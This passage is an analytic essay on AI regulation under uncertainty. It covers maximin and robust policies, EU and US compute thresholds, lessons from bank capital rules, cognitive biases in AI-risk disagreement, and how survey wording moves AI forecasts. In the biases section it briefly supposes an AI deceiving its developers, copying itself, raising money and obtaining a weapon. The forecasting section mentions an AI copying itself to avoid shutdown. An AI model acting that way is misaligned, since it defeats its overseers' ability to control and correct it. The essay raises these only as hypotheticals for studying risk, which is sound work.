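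Economists have long objected that maximin makes sense only for people with infinite risk aversion. Sunstein rejects this objection because it assumes probabilities that nobody has. Milton Friedman denied that Knightian uncertainty exists, arguing that we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every event. Sunstein answers that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but that this doesn't show the dogs never face real uncertainty.

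He gives more weight to the objection that pure uncertainty is rare. A regulator may be able to say that the probability of catastrophe is between 1 and 5 per cent, and sometimes that is enough to choose a rule. In the version of the table with −1,000, licensing is better only above about 8 per cent, so light rules would be better anywhere between 1 and 5 per cent.

Sunstein suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much one gives up by avoiding it. If allowing a technology would bring $2 billion a year at best and lose $10 million at worst, a ban makes little sense even when nobody knows the odds. This works only if people can say roughly how bad each outcome is, which is hardest when one of them is human extinction. A precaution can also create uncertain risks of its own. For example, strict licensing in one country might push development to another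 with weaker rules. Views of the worst case can also change over time. Earlier writers applied maximin to nuclear power and genetically modified crops, and Sunstein now considers both examples badly out of date.

### Policies that do tolerably well everywhere

Robust decision making starts with candidate policies instead of probabilities. Analysts test each policy against many possible futures, find the conditions under which it fails, and try to fix it. They want a policy that does acceptably well in all of those futures, even if it isn't the best choice in any of them. *Price-Based vs. Quantity-Based Environmental Regulation under Knightian Uncertainty* applies a related method, robust satisficing, to the choice between taxing emissions and limiting their quantity, on the grounds that nobody can maximise expected benefits without known probabilities.

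In the licensing example, the repair might be light rules with a licensing system that switches on when tests or incidents reveal severe risk. Suppose this staged policy gives −50 if the risk is severe, because licensing starts late, and 80 if it is mild, because firms have to prepare for licences they never need. It meets both of the standards that no single policy met before. Its maximum regret is 20, compared with 80 for licensing and 60 for light rules. For any p, its expected value is at most 20 below that of the best alternative. Strict licensing is still the maximin choice, but only by 10 points.

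All this assumes that the warning comes in time. Simulating many futures in which regulators notice the danger early is no evidence that they will. If the warning comes too late, the staged policy could do as badly as light rules when the risk is severe, while still doing worse than light rules when the risk is mild. Analysts also have to decide which futures to test and what counts as acceptable, and their guesses about probability can easily influence both decisions.

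### Training compute as a rule of thumb

Lawmakers have mostly used a cruder method than any of these, which is to count the arithmetic operations used to train a model (its training compute) and impose extra duties above a fixed number. The European Union's *AI Act* presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. California and New York set their threshold at 10²⁶, as did a US executive order that has since been revoked. Meta's Llama 3 405B falls between the two thresholds, at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations by an Austrian regulator's estimate, reported in Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*.

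A compute threshold uses compute as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for danger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes thresholds as compromises between what ought to attract scrutiny and what regulators can measure. Compute is a number, and a regulator can act on it early, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points out, whereas tests for dangerous capabilities miss the failures that nobody has thought of. The burden also falls on few firms. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimated that only a few companies could carry out the largest training runs, and only once or twice a year.

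Nobody has derived a limit on training compute from a risk calculation that others accept. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals for international AI agreements. Four of them specify compute limits, and the level above which they would prohibit training ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference.

A fixed threshold also goes out of date in two opposite ways. Training compute for the most advanced systems has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). At that rate, it grows tenfold in about 20 months, which equals the gap between the European and American thresholds. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models that are no longer near the frontier. Meanwhile, better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute, so some dangerous models may stay below the threshold. Raising it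 reduces the first problem but makes the second worse.

Developers can also get a capable model without crossing the training-compute threshold. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, lists four techniques from earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more compute when the model runs. The last needs no extra training. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that would take 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10²⁴ if the model can reason at length or try many times. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites the compute used in pre-training, the first stage of training, as an example of a proxy that went wrong as reinforcement learning and computing at the time of use became more important. It instead defines frontier AI by performance, as systems no more than a year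 behind the best on a broad set of tests. That definition keeps up with the technology, but someone has to run the tests, and a developer can't be sure before training whether a model will count as frontier AI.

The EU law allows for some of this. The European Commission must amend the 10²⁵ threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. It can also designate a model as a systemic risk on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, according to the Commission's *Article 51* page, so a model can come under the stricter rules without reaching the threshold.

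Updating the threshold has been slow, though. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal note made reviewing the threshold a priority for the year and gave less priority to the criteria for systemic risk. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to changing it despite requests from experts and EU governments. The EU amended the law in July, but Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the changes did not suspend or postpone the duties on general-purpose models. From 2 August, the Commission could evaluate those models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million,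 according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Ansari still listed 10²⁵ as the threshold in force in September, so the Commission had gained these powers before updating the threshold.

Ansari concludes that training compute works as a first screen for models that deserve a closer look, but can't be the whole system. That seems right. Flagging some harmless models is acceptable if the next step is a test and not a ban. Missing a dangerous model does more damage, so the Commission's power to designate models below the threshold matters more than the exact threshold.

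### Do simple rules work for AI as they do for banks?

The best-known case for simple regulation comes from finance. In *The dog and the frisbee*, Haldane and Madouros (2012) argued that bank regulators should use simple rules in a complex world, as a dog does when it catches a frisbee. The dog doesn't do any physics; it runs so that its angle of gaze stays roughly constant. The international Basel rules on bank capital, by contrast, had grown from 30 pages in 1988 to 616 in 2010.

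Haldane and Madouros, both at the Bank of England, compared two measures of a bank's safety. The leverage ratio divides a bank's capital by its assets and counts every asset equally. The risk-weighted ratio counts riskier assets more heavily, often using the bank's own models, which can contain millions of estimated numbers. Haldane and Madouros looked at about 100 of the world's largest banks, 37 of which failed or needed government help in the financial crisis. Before the crisis, those 37 had leverage ratios 1.2 percentage points lower on average than the other banks, but their risk-weighted ratios were not significantly different.

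The explanation they favour is overfitting, in which a model mistakes accidents in past data for lasting patterns. Apart from pure chance, the average squared error of a forecast has two parts:

error = bias² + variance

A simple model has more bias than a complex one because it leaves things out. But a complex model has more variance, meaning that its many estimates change a lot from one set of data to the next. When data are scarce, variance does more harm than bias. Haldane and Madouros simulated stock-price movements and found that with less than about two years of daily data, a simple model forecast better than the true model that had generated the prices. The true model needed over 400 years of data to do better than a much simpler one. Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2021), in *Taking uncertainty seriously*, also found that simple methods can sometimes do better than complex ones in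 financial regulation, especially with limited data.

There is even less data on AI disasters than on banking disasters, which is a good argument against an elaborate formula for AI risk but doesn't show that any particular simple rule works. Haldane and Madouros could check the leverage ratio against 37 bank failures, but there is no comparable list of AI catastrophes for testing a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Leverage is also closer than computation to what regulators care about, since capital absorbs a bank's losses. And a leverage ratio of 4 per cent means much the same from one year to the next, whereas the capability that developers can get from 10²⁵ operations keeps changing.

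Another problem is that firms can adapt to rules. Supporters of simple financial rules consider them "easier to monitor and tougher to game", as Kwak (2012) puts it. Compute thresholds are easy to state, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that they depend on figures developers report themselves, with no independent technical check. The techniques Ansari lists suggest that the thresholds aren't especially hard to game either.

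When Haldane and Madouros studied about 8,500 mostly small American banks, the result reversed, and risk-weighted capital predicted failure while the leverage ratio did not. They suggest that risk weights may work better for simpler banks. But American banks were already subject to a leverage limit, and they may have responded by buying riskier assets. In that case, the leverage ratio became less informative because regulators had used it, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

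Further tests on the same American banks again favour simplicity. A model with five indicators, fitted to 100 banks, predicted failures among other banks less well than any one of the indicators alone. Even when fitted to 1,000 banks, it did worse than a single measure of liquidity. These tests don't show whether the leverage limit changed the banks' behaviour, which is the question that matters most for AI.

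Haldane and Madouros supported putting the leverage and risk-weighted ratios on a more equal footing, so that a bank could not escape scrutiny by managing only one of them. An equivalent rule for AI would combine a training-compute threshold with tests of what a model can do, and regulators would revise the threshold on a fixed schedule. The EU already has the legal power to do both but has set no schedule, so the Commission has to fit the update in among its other work.

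They also wanted bank supervisors to be fewer, more experienced and freer to use their judgement. They acknowledged that good rules of thumb come from long experience, which is hard to gain when a systemic banking crisis may happen only once or twice a century. AI supervisors have much less experience, and the Commission has had its enforcement powers over general-purpose models only since August 2026.

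## Can cognitive biases explain why people disagree about AI risk?

The rules a government chooses for AI depend partly on how likely it thinks a disaster is, and informed people's estimates differ by a factor of more than 100. In a 2023 study, two groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse with no recovery) by 2100. After eight weeks of reading and discussion, one group's median estimate was 20 per cent and the other's was 0.12 per cent.

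Each side can easily attribute the other's estimate of AI risk to a cognitive bias. Films about killer robots may have influenced worried people too much, and unworried people may be unable to imagine a disaster that has never happened. Either explanation could be right, but there is little direct evidence for either. Researchers found most of these biases in tasks unrelated to AI, and several could make people worry too much or too little.

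### Which biases might matter?

In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky applied research on heuristics and biases to disasters that could kill much or all of humanity. He is now famous for warning that advanced AI could kill everyone, but the chapter covers global risks in general. He acknowledged that researchers had not yet built up an experimental literature on how people think about extinction.

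Scope neglect is the tendency to respond in much the same way to problems of very different sizes. In one study, people would accept an average tax increase of $80 to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, while other groups would accept $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. In a study of drinking water, a 600-fold increase in the risk of death raised the amount people would pay only fourfold. If people react to AI in the same way, they may want to spend only slightly more on preventing a billion deaths than a million. But scope neglect can't explain the gap between 20 and 0.12 per cent, because those figures are estimates of how likely a disaster is, not how much it matters.

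Overconfidence is a better candidate. Alpert and Raiffa asked people for ranges that they were 98 per cent sure contained the answers to general-knowledge questions. About 20 of the 1,000 answers should have fallen outside the ranges, but 426 did. In a second experiment, feedback and a long explanation of the problem reduced the share of misses from 34 to 19 per cent, still far above the expected 2 per cent. Yudkowsky gives one of his own forecasts as an example. He once put a 90 per cent chance on AI being developed between 2005 and 2025, with 2018 as the most likely year, and later called this "complete gibberish". Overconfidence makes probabilities too extreme, so it could affect both people who are sure of disaster and people who are sure of safety.

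Roy-Stang and Davies (2025), in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, extended the list to about 20 biases and applied them to AI developers, safety researchers, policymakers and the public. They picked biases that seemed relevant from published lists, including Yudkowsky's, then dropped any that had less convincing evidence or for which they could find no meaningful AI example. Psychologists have named more than 200 biases, so a search for ones that fit AI was bound to find some. Their method is a reasonable way to produce hypotheses, but it can't show which biases affect people's views of AI, or by how much.

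They propose experiments for most of the biases. One would test whether people think it more likely that Meta will create human-level AI this century than that someone will. Another would test whether mentioning the year 2050 moves people's forecasts closer to that date. They ran none of these experiments, and some of the evidence they borrow from other fields is weak. For instance, their section on priming cites a field study in which a company became more efficient after its chief executive sent emails containing words such as "accomplish". They acknowledge that several such findings have not replicated.

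### How the same bias can point either way

Availability, or judging by the examples that come to mind, affects how people see ordinary risks. In a study by Lichtenstein and colleagues, people thought that accidents killed as many people as disease, when disease killed about 16 times as many. A follow-up study found that such errors correlated with how often two newspapers reported each cause of death (0.85 and 0.89).

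People who judge risks by how easily they can recall examples (the availability heuristic) could fear AI too little, because nobody remembers a human extinction. Yudkowsky compares them to people on flood plains, who tend to treat the worst recent flood as the worst possible. Someone who has seen only minor AI failures may likewise assume that all AI failures will be minor.

Availability could also make people fear AI too much. *The Terminator* gives them a vivid example of machines turning on humanity, and he complained that journalists cited the films as if they were documentaries. Roy-Stang and Davies add that people who keep seeing headlines about AI doom may come to believe them whatever the evidence. They also point out that companies can have the opposite effect by repeatedly advertising their products as safe. Films could have either effect too, since in many of them somebody saves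 the world. To attribute a person's estimate to availability, one would have to know which examples came to her mind and what she would have said without them.

The conjunction fallacy has the same problem. People commit it when they rate a combination of events as more likely than one of those events alone. At a forecasting congress, one group of professional analysts estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both a suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group gave higher probabilities, even though every case that fits the longer description also fits the shorter one.

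A detailed story about AI could seem more likely than it is for the same reason. Suppose the story requires an AI system to deceive its developers, copy itself to other computers, raise money, obtain a weapon and use it. If each of these five steps has an 80 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has only a 33 per cent chance.

An argument that AI is safe can also depend on several steps. If it relies on five safeguards that all have to work, and each is 90 per cent reliable and fails independently, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one fails. Yudkowsky also argues that humanity could go extinct in many different ways, and that people underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely things will happen. Ten independent routes to disaster with a 1 per cent chance each give a total of nearly 10 per cent. Sceptics and worried people can therefore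 each accuse the other of misjudging combined probabilities. To settle the dispute, they would have to discuss AI and its safeguards rather than psychology, including how many routes to disaster there are, how likely each step is and whether one safeguard would catch another's failure.

Base-rate neglect is also hard to apply. Roy-Stang and Davies suggest that people may predict the success of an AI project without asking how often similar projects succeed, which could lead them to overestimate or underestimate its difficulty. They note that people usually give base rates too little weight rather than ignoring them. But to use a base rate for AI catastrophe, people first have to decide which past events are similar enough to count.

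### The debunking argument

Some people use a bias as a reason to dismiss a belief altogether. This is a debunking argument, and it goes roughly as follows:

1. A person believes that the risk from AI is high (or low).
2. She believes this because of a cognitive bias.
3. The bias would have led her to believe it whether or not it was true.
4. So her belief is unjustified, unless she has another good reason for it.

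Showing that a bias led someone to a belief about AI risk calls her reasons into question, but doesn't settle whether the belief is true. If a film convinced her that AI is dangerous, she has a poor reason for thinking so, but AI may still be dangerous. And if the same argument works equally well against people who think the risk is low, it leaves us with no estimate of the risk rather than a low one.

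The second premise needs the most evidence. Anyone who relies on it has to show that the bias operates when people like her think about AI, that it pushes them towards her belief, and that it is large enough to account for that belief. Suppose an experiment found that watching a film about killer robots raises people's estimates of catastrophe by half. Correcting an estimate of 20 per cent for that would give about 13 per cent, which is still more than 100 times 0.12 per cent. Even anchoring, one of the most reliable biases known, less than doubled the median answer in the wheel-of-fortune experiment. Very small probabilities may be easier to shift, and the wording of the question may also matter, but the claim that a bias explains the whole gap still needs evidence that the bias is that large.

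The third premise can fail too. Availability often works well because common events are easier to remember. If AI accidents appear in the news more often because there are more of them, someone who becomes more worried is responding to evidence.

Yudkowsky warned against using his own chapter in this way. He argued that anyone who finds a true idea uncomfortable can find a bias that seems to explain it. He advised critics to look for factual mistakes first: "If there are no factual errors, then what matters the psychology?" He also cited experiments by Taber and Lodge on gun control and affirmative action, in which people spent more effort attacking arguments they disagreed with than arguments they liked. Politically knowledgeable people did this more, because they knew more that they could use in counterarguments. Teaching officials about cognitive bias could therefore make them better at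 dismissing their opponents without making them better at judging AI.

### Do feelings about a technology distort views of its risk?

Research on the affect heuristic, the habit of judging something by whether it feels good or bad, comes closer to supporting a debunking argument. Finucane and colleagues gave people information about either the risks or the benefits of technologies such as nuclear power. Information that made a technology seem riskier also made it seem less beneficial, even though it contained nothing about benefits, and information that made it seem less beneficial also made it seem riskier. The effect was much stronger when people had to answer quickly. Because the experimenters chose which information people saw, they could tell in which direction it changed the other judgement.

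Familiarity may weaken the effect. Ganzach found that when financial analysts liked an unfamiliar share, they expected it to have both high returns and low risk. With familiar shares, they expected riskier ones to return more, as economic theory predicts.

Most people know little about future AI, so their feelings could easily influence their estimates of its risk. Yudkowsky says this happened to him. He expected larger benefits from AI than from any other technology, and at first he felt no anxiety about it. He changed his mind after studying the problems in more detail. Somebody who dislikes AI because it threatens her job could instead overestimate the danger.

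The psychologist Paul Slovic found in the 1980s that two qualities explain much of how the public ranks hazards. One is dread, which is high for hazards that seem uncontrollable and could kill many people at once. The other is unfamiliarity, which is high for hazards that are new and hard to observe. Advanced AI plausibly has both, which might explain why it frightens people more than, say, cars do. But high ratings on both scales wouldn't show that people overestimate the risk, because they ought to consider whether AI is controllable and whether it could kill many people. To find an error, researchers would have to compare people's estimates with the true risk, which nobody knows for AI.

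### What happened when the two sides worked together?

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues looked for other explanations in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the 2023 study behind the figures of 20 and 0.12 per cent. They organised an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why, with 11 sceptics and 11 people who were concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events, and the other two were experts in the field. The concerned group were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and by members of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common. The study can therefore help to explain why these two groups disagree, but it can't show what experts in general think.

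For eight weeks in April and May, the participants read background material, made forecasts and debated online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The table gives the median answers.

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same question at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
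| AI better than humans at over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The estimates barely converged, and the debate may not have been the cause. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to policymakers and the public paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

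Rosenberg and colleagues tested four possible reasons for the disagreement. They found moderate evidence against the idea that the groups disagreed because they hadn't engaged with or understood each other, since each could summarise the other's arguments well.

Different expectations about the next few years explained little of the disagreement either. The participants looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Sceptics generally did not find theoretical arguments persuasive but would worry more if they saw such abilities demonstrated, while concerned participants would worry less if years of progress went by without them. Even so, learning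 the answer should narrow the gap between the estimates of a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant only from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points. More familiar topics, such as the effect of AI on the economy, were weaker cruxes.

The two groups were much closer in their long-term forecasts. They almost agreed on the chance of very capable AI by 2100, and differed by only 10 percentage points on the chance of severe harm within 1,000 years. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be about timing, though not all of it. The 1,000-year question also covered less extreme outcomes, such as the loss of half the population or very low well-being. The sceptics were also more doubtful that an advanced AI could easily kill every living human.

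The fourth possible reason was a difference in worldview. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, so the rapid extinction of humanity is unlikely. The concerned group started from the observation that a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. Both groups used the past as a guide but disagreed about which part of it resembles advanced AI. An accusation of base-rate neglect wouldn't settle much, because no formula for combining base rates with evidence can resolve that disagreement.

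The sceptics also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. That is a sensible precaution against the conjunction fallacy, but it could lead someone to dismiss a danger that nobody can demonstrate until it is too late.

None of this rules out bias, which could survive eight weeks of effort. Rosenberg and colleagues did not try to create or remove any particular bias, and they leave open whether motives other than accuracy influenced the participants. They describe the sceptics as "somewhat anchored" on slow change, but nobody had shown the sceptics an arbitrary number, so the term is used more loosely here than in the wheel-of-fortune experiment. They also found that, for each group, one of the most informative questions was whether its own peers would change their minds. These participants may be conforming, or they may reasonably expect well-informed colleagues to change their minds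 only because of new evidence.

Researchers can also look for the source of a disagreement in the arguments themselves. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, does this with debates between AI "doomers" and "boomers" on the Lex Fridman podcast. It sorts each side's premises into definitions, facts, causes and moral values. This makes the dispute easier to investigate than a general charge of bias does, because people can check a factual premise and at least argue about a moral one. A bias could still explain why someone accepts a premise, but anyone making that claim would have to say which premise and provide evidence.

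### Does either side have a better record?

The collaboration followed a longer forecasting tournament in 2022 that had a similar result. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI. Neither group persuaded the other much in four months of discussion, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

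If one group were more biased, it might also make worse predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran both projects, checked the tournament forecasts on 38 questions that had been resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both did much better than educated members of the public. Their similar accuracy gives no reason to trust one group's estimate for 2100 over the other's, though accuracy over three years may not carry over to such long-range forecasts.

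Both groups underestimated progress in AI. They overestimated improvements in climate technology, so they did not underestimate technological progress in general. Unlike most of the biases on the two lists, this error was measured on AI itself, and its direction is known. It may matter more for the sceptics, who expected most of the danger to come after 2100. If AI develops faster than they assumed, some of that danger should arrive earlier, and their estimate of the risk this century should rise. The error doesn't show that AI is more dangerous than either group thought, because a system can improve quickly without becoming harmful.

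## How much does wording change AI forecasts and views on regulation?

Two groups of forecasters can disagree because they hold different beliefs, as the sceptics and the concerned participants did, or because they answered different questions. In surveys of AI researchers, changing the wording has moved the expected arrival of human-level AI by decades. Among the public, changing the format cut the estimated risk of extinction by a factor of nearly a million. Short messages about AI policy seem to have much less effect.

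### Every task or every occupation?

Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports forecasts from 2,778 researchers in the 2023 round. One question was about high-level machine intelligence, which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another was about full automation of labour, which arrives when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions excluded work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and both were about feasibility, not adoption.

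The combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. Each researcher gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves and found the year in which the average reached 50 per cent, so these dates are not median answers.

All four rounds of the survey show a gap of more than 50 years.

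| Survey round | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The occupation date for 2016 adds the 122 years reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which had 352 respondents, to 2016. The last row comes from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts collected these answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, so they predate more than 18 months of progress. Only 10 per cent of the people it contacted replied, and the sample probably underrepresents researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these conferences.

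The two dates seem to be in the wrong order. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. The occupation date should therefore be no later than the task date.

The two questions differ in more than their wording, so the gap may not be strictly a framing effect. Only the task question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, so a researcher who expects a war might give a later date for occupations. The occupation question also came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may make full automation seem further away. Some people may have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or thought about adoption despite the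 instructions. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what caused the gap.

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) re-examines the individual answers. Most researchers who answered the occupation question fell into two large clusters: one put the chance of full automation by 2080 and by 2100 near zero, and the other put it near 100 per cent. The average date of 2116 therefore describes few of them well. The two groups may have understood the question differently, or they may have disagreed about the forecast.

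Wording in a broad sense clearly matters, since random groups of similar experts gave answers decades apart to what should be nearly the same question. To show that the words "task" and "occupation" cause the gap, researchers would have to give both groups the same assumptions and preceding questions.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

In a cleaner comparison from the same surveys, AI Impacts gave half the researchers fixed-probability questions, which ask how many years it will be until a milestone has a 10, 50 or 90 per cent chance of having happened. The other half answered fixed-year questions, which ask how likely the milestone is within, for example, 10, 20 or 40 years. Adamczewski lists the median answers to the task question in 2023.

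| Fixed-probability question | Median answer | Fixed-year question | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | Chance within 10 years | 10% |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | Chance within 20 years | 30% |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | Chance within 40 years | 50% |

Both question formats measure the same curve of probability over time. If half the researchers think the chance will reach 50 per cent within 20 years, half should answer at least 50 per cent when asked about 20 years, but the median answer was only 30 per cent. After Grace and colleagues fitted and averaged the curves, the average curve reached 50 per cent after 17 years for the fixed-probability group and after 34 years for the fixed-year group.

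This is much closer to a true framing effect, because the event and its definition stay the same. It also appears for narrower milestones. In the fixed-probability group, 85 per cent of researchers thought retail sales jobs had at least a 50 per cent chance of being automatable by 2043. In the fixed-year group, the median estimate of that chance was 50 per cent.

Anchoring could explain the difference between the two question formats. A researcher who sees 10, 20 and 40 years on the page may spread her probabilities over that range, while one who sees 10, 50 and 90 per cent has no years to start from. The survey can't separate this explanation from others. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight. The well-known date of 2047 combines the two formats' results of roughly 2040 and 2057.

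Changes in the forecasts over time are easier to trust than the dates themselves, because AI Impacts repeats its questions. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the task date moved 13 years earlier and the occupation date 48 years earlier. The 2023 survey drew on researchers from six publication venues instead of two, but this made no notable difference to opinions. Even the question format that produced later forecasts in 2023 gave a wait of 34 years, compared with 37 years in the combined forecast for 2022. So researchers had come to expect human-level AI sooner, although the number of years depends on the question.

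Not every change of wording has an effect. Grace and colleagues also asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, and one version of the question listed reducing bias in AI models as an extra example of such research. The answers to the two versions differed by an effect size of 0.03, which could easily be chance.

### How likely is extinction?

In 2023, the researchers also received one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

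| What would cause it | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | 19.4% | 10% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 14.4% | 5% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the second estimate should be no higher than the first. The second mean is higher by about 2.7 times the standard error of the difference, which is unlikely to be due to chance and looks like the conjunction fallacy.

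Another question produced lower answers. It asked people to assume that high-level machine intelligence exists and to divide 100 per cent among outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad. On average, they gave 9 per cent to extremely bad outcomes, "e.g. human extinction". Having to assign percentages to the good outcomes as well may have lowered this figure, although assuming that the technology exists might be expected to raise it.

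The medians also look more precise than they are. Between 2023 and 2024, the median answer to the first question doubled from 5 to 10 per cent, while the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump when a few people move from 5 to 10. Portfolio reports that, across all three versions of the question in 2024, only 51 per cent of researchers answered 10 per cent or more.

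The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger effect among the public. It surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2 per cent. A follow-up survey asked for odds instead and gave examples of low-probability events. Grace and colleagues, who cite the work as an extreme example, describe the answers to the two surveys as nearly six orders of magnitude apart. A drop of six orders of magnitude would take the estimate from 2 per cent (1 in 50) to 1 in 50 million. In a population of 8 billion, that would reduce expected deaths from 160 million to 160.

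The institute changed both the format and the examples, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. Someone who thinks extinction is almost impossible may write 1 per cent because it is the smallest whole number above zero, while odds let her give a much smaller answer. A list of rare events may also act as an anchor by suggesting that extinction is rare too. Many of these people probably had no settled number in mind, and the lower number isn't better just because they had more help producing it.

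The answer format can also change how the public compares with superforecasters and specialists. In the institute's 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the same risk was 0.38 per cent among superforecasters and 3 per cent among specialists. The public's estimate falls between the two when given as a percentage (2 per cent), but far below both when given as odds.

AI researchers' estimates may be less sensitive to wording. Grace and colleagues suggest that quantitative training could reduce the effect, and they found that researchers who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher estimates. A drop to one in many millions therefore seems unlikely, but they didn't test this by giving researchers the odds version.

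### Which numbers belong in a policy document?

The wording and format of a question matter most when a rule depends on a threshold. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports on an MIT study in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. It adds that many risk frameworks treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, and that such a risk would normally trigger compulsory measures. The experts answered over three rounds and saw one another's reasoning, which should reduce misunderstandings. But if the format pushes everyone's answers up or down, more discussion in the same format won't correct it. In the AI Impacts survey, small changes of wording moved the median between 5 and 10 per cent.

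The MIT study also defined "catastrophe" broadly, to include more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The 10 per cent is therefore not an estimate of the chance of extinction.

Newspapers can change the meaning of an estimate when they shorten it. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, September 2026) quoted Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, as putting the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. The summary at the top of the article attributed the estimate to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" and changed the period to "this decade", which ends several years sooner. The median of 10 per cent in the 2024 survey has no deadline and includes permanent disempowerment, but a speaker could summarise all three estimates as "experts say 10 per cent".

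Writers also choose which answer to repeat. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that gave a date for human-level AI. Six gave only the task date, and one gave both. He argues for combining the two questions, so that nobody can pick the answer that suits them, and for giving the years for two different probabilities instead of a single year. Combined his way, the researchers' answers imply a 20 per cent chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80 per cent chance by 2103.

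Quoting two points is a clear improvement because it shows how uncertain the forecast is. Combining the questions is more debatable, because if researchers took them to be about different events, the combined date of 2073 describes neither event. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence in this step, and very low confidence in his choice to take the median of the researchers' curves instead of the mean. It seems better to print both dates, each with its question.

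A policy document that uses such a forecast should at least give the event, the deadline, the format and the date of the survey. Its writers can then check whether the other wording would change their recommendation. A cheap programme to prepare for automation may be worth having whether the right date is 2047 or 2116, but an expensive one that is worthwhile only if automation comes by 2050 needs better evidence than either survey question provides.

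### Different quantities that look like different wordings

Sometimes two numbers differ because they measure different things. METR tests AI models on software tasks and records how long each task takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the longest horizon at 80 per cent success as 1.5 hours in April 2026. The horizon is longer at 50 per cent success, because models fail more often on longer tasks.

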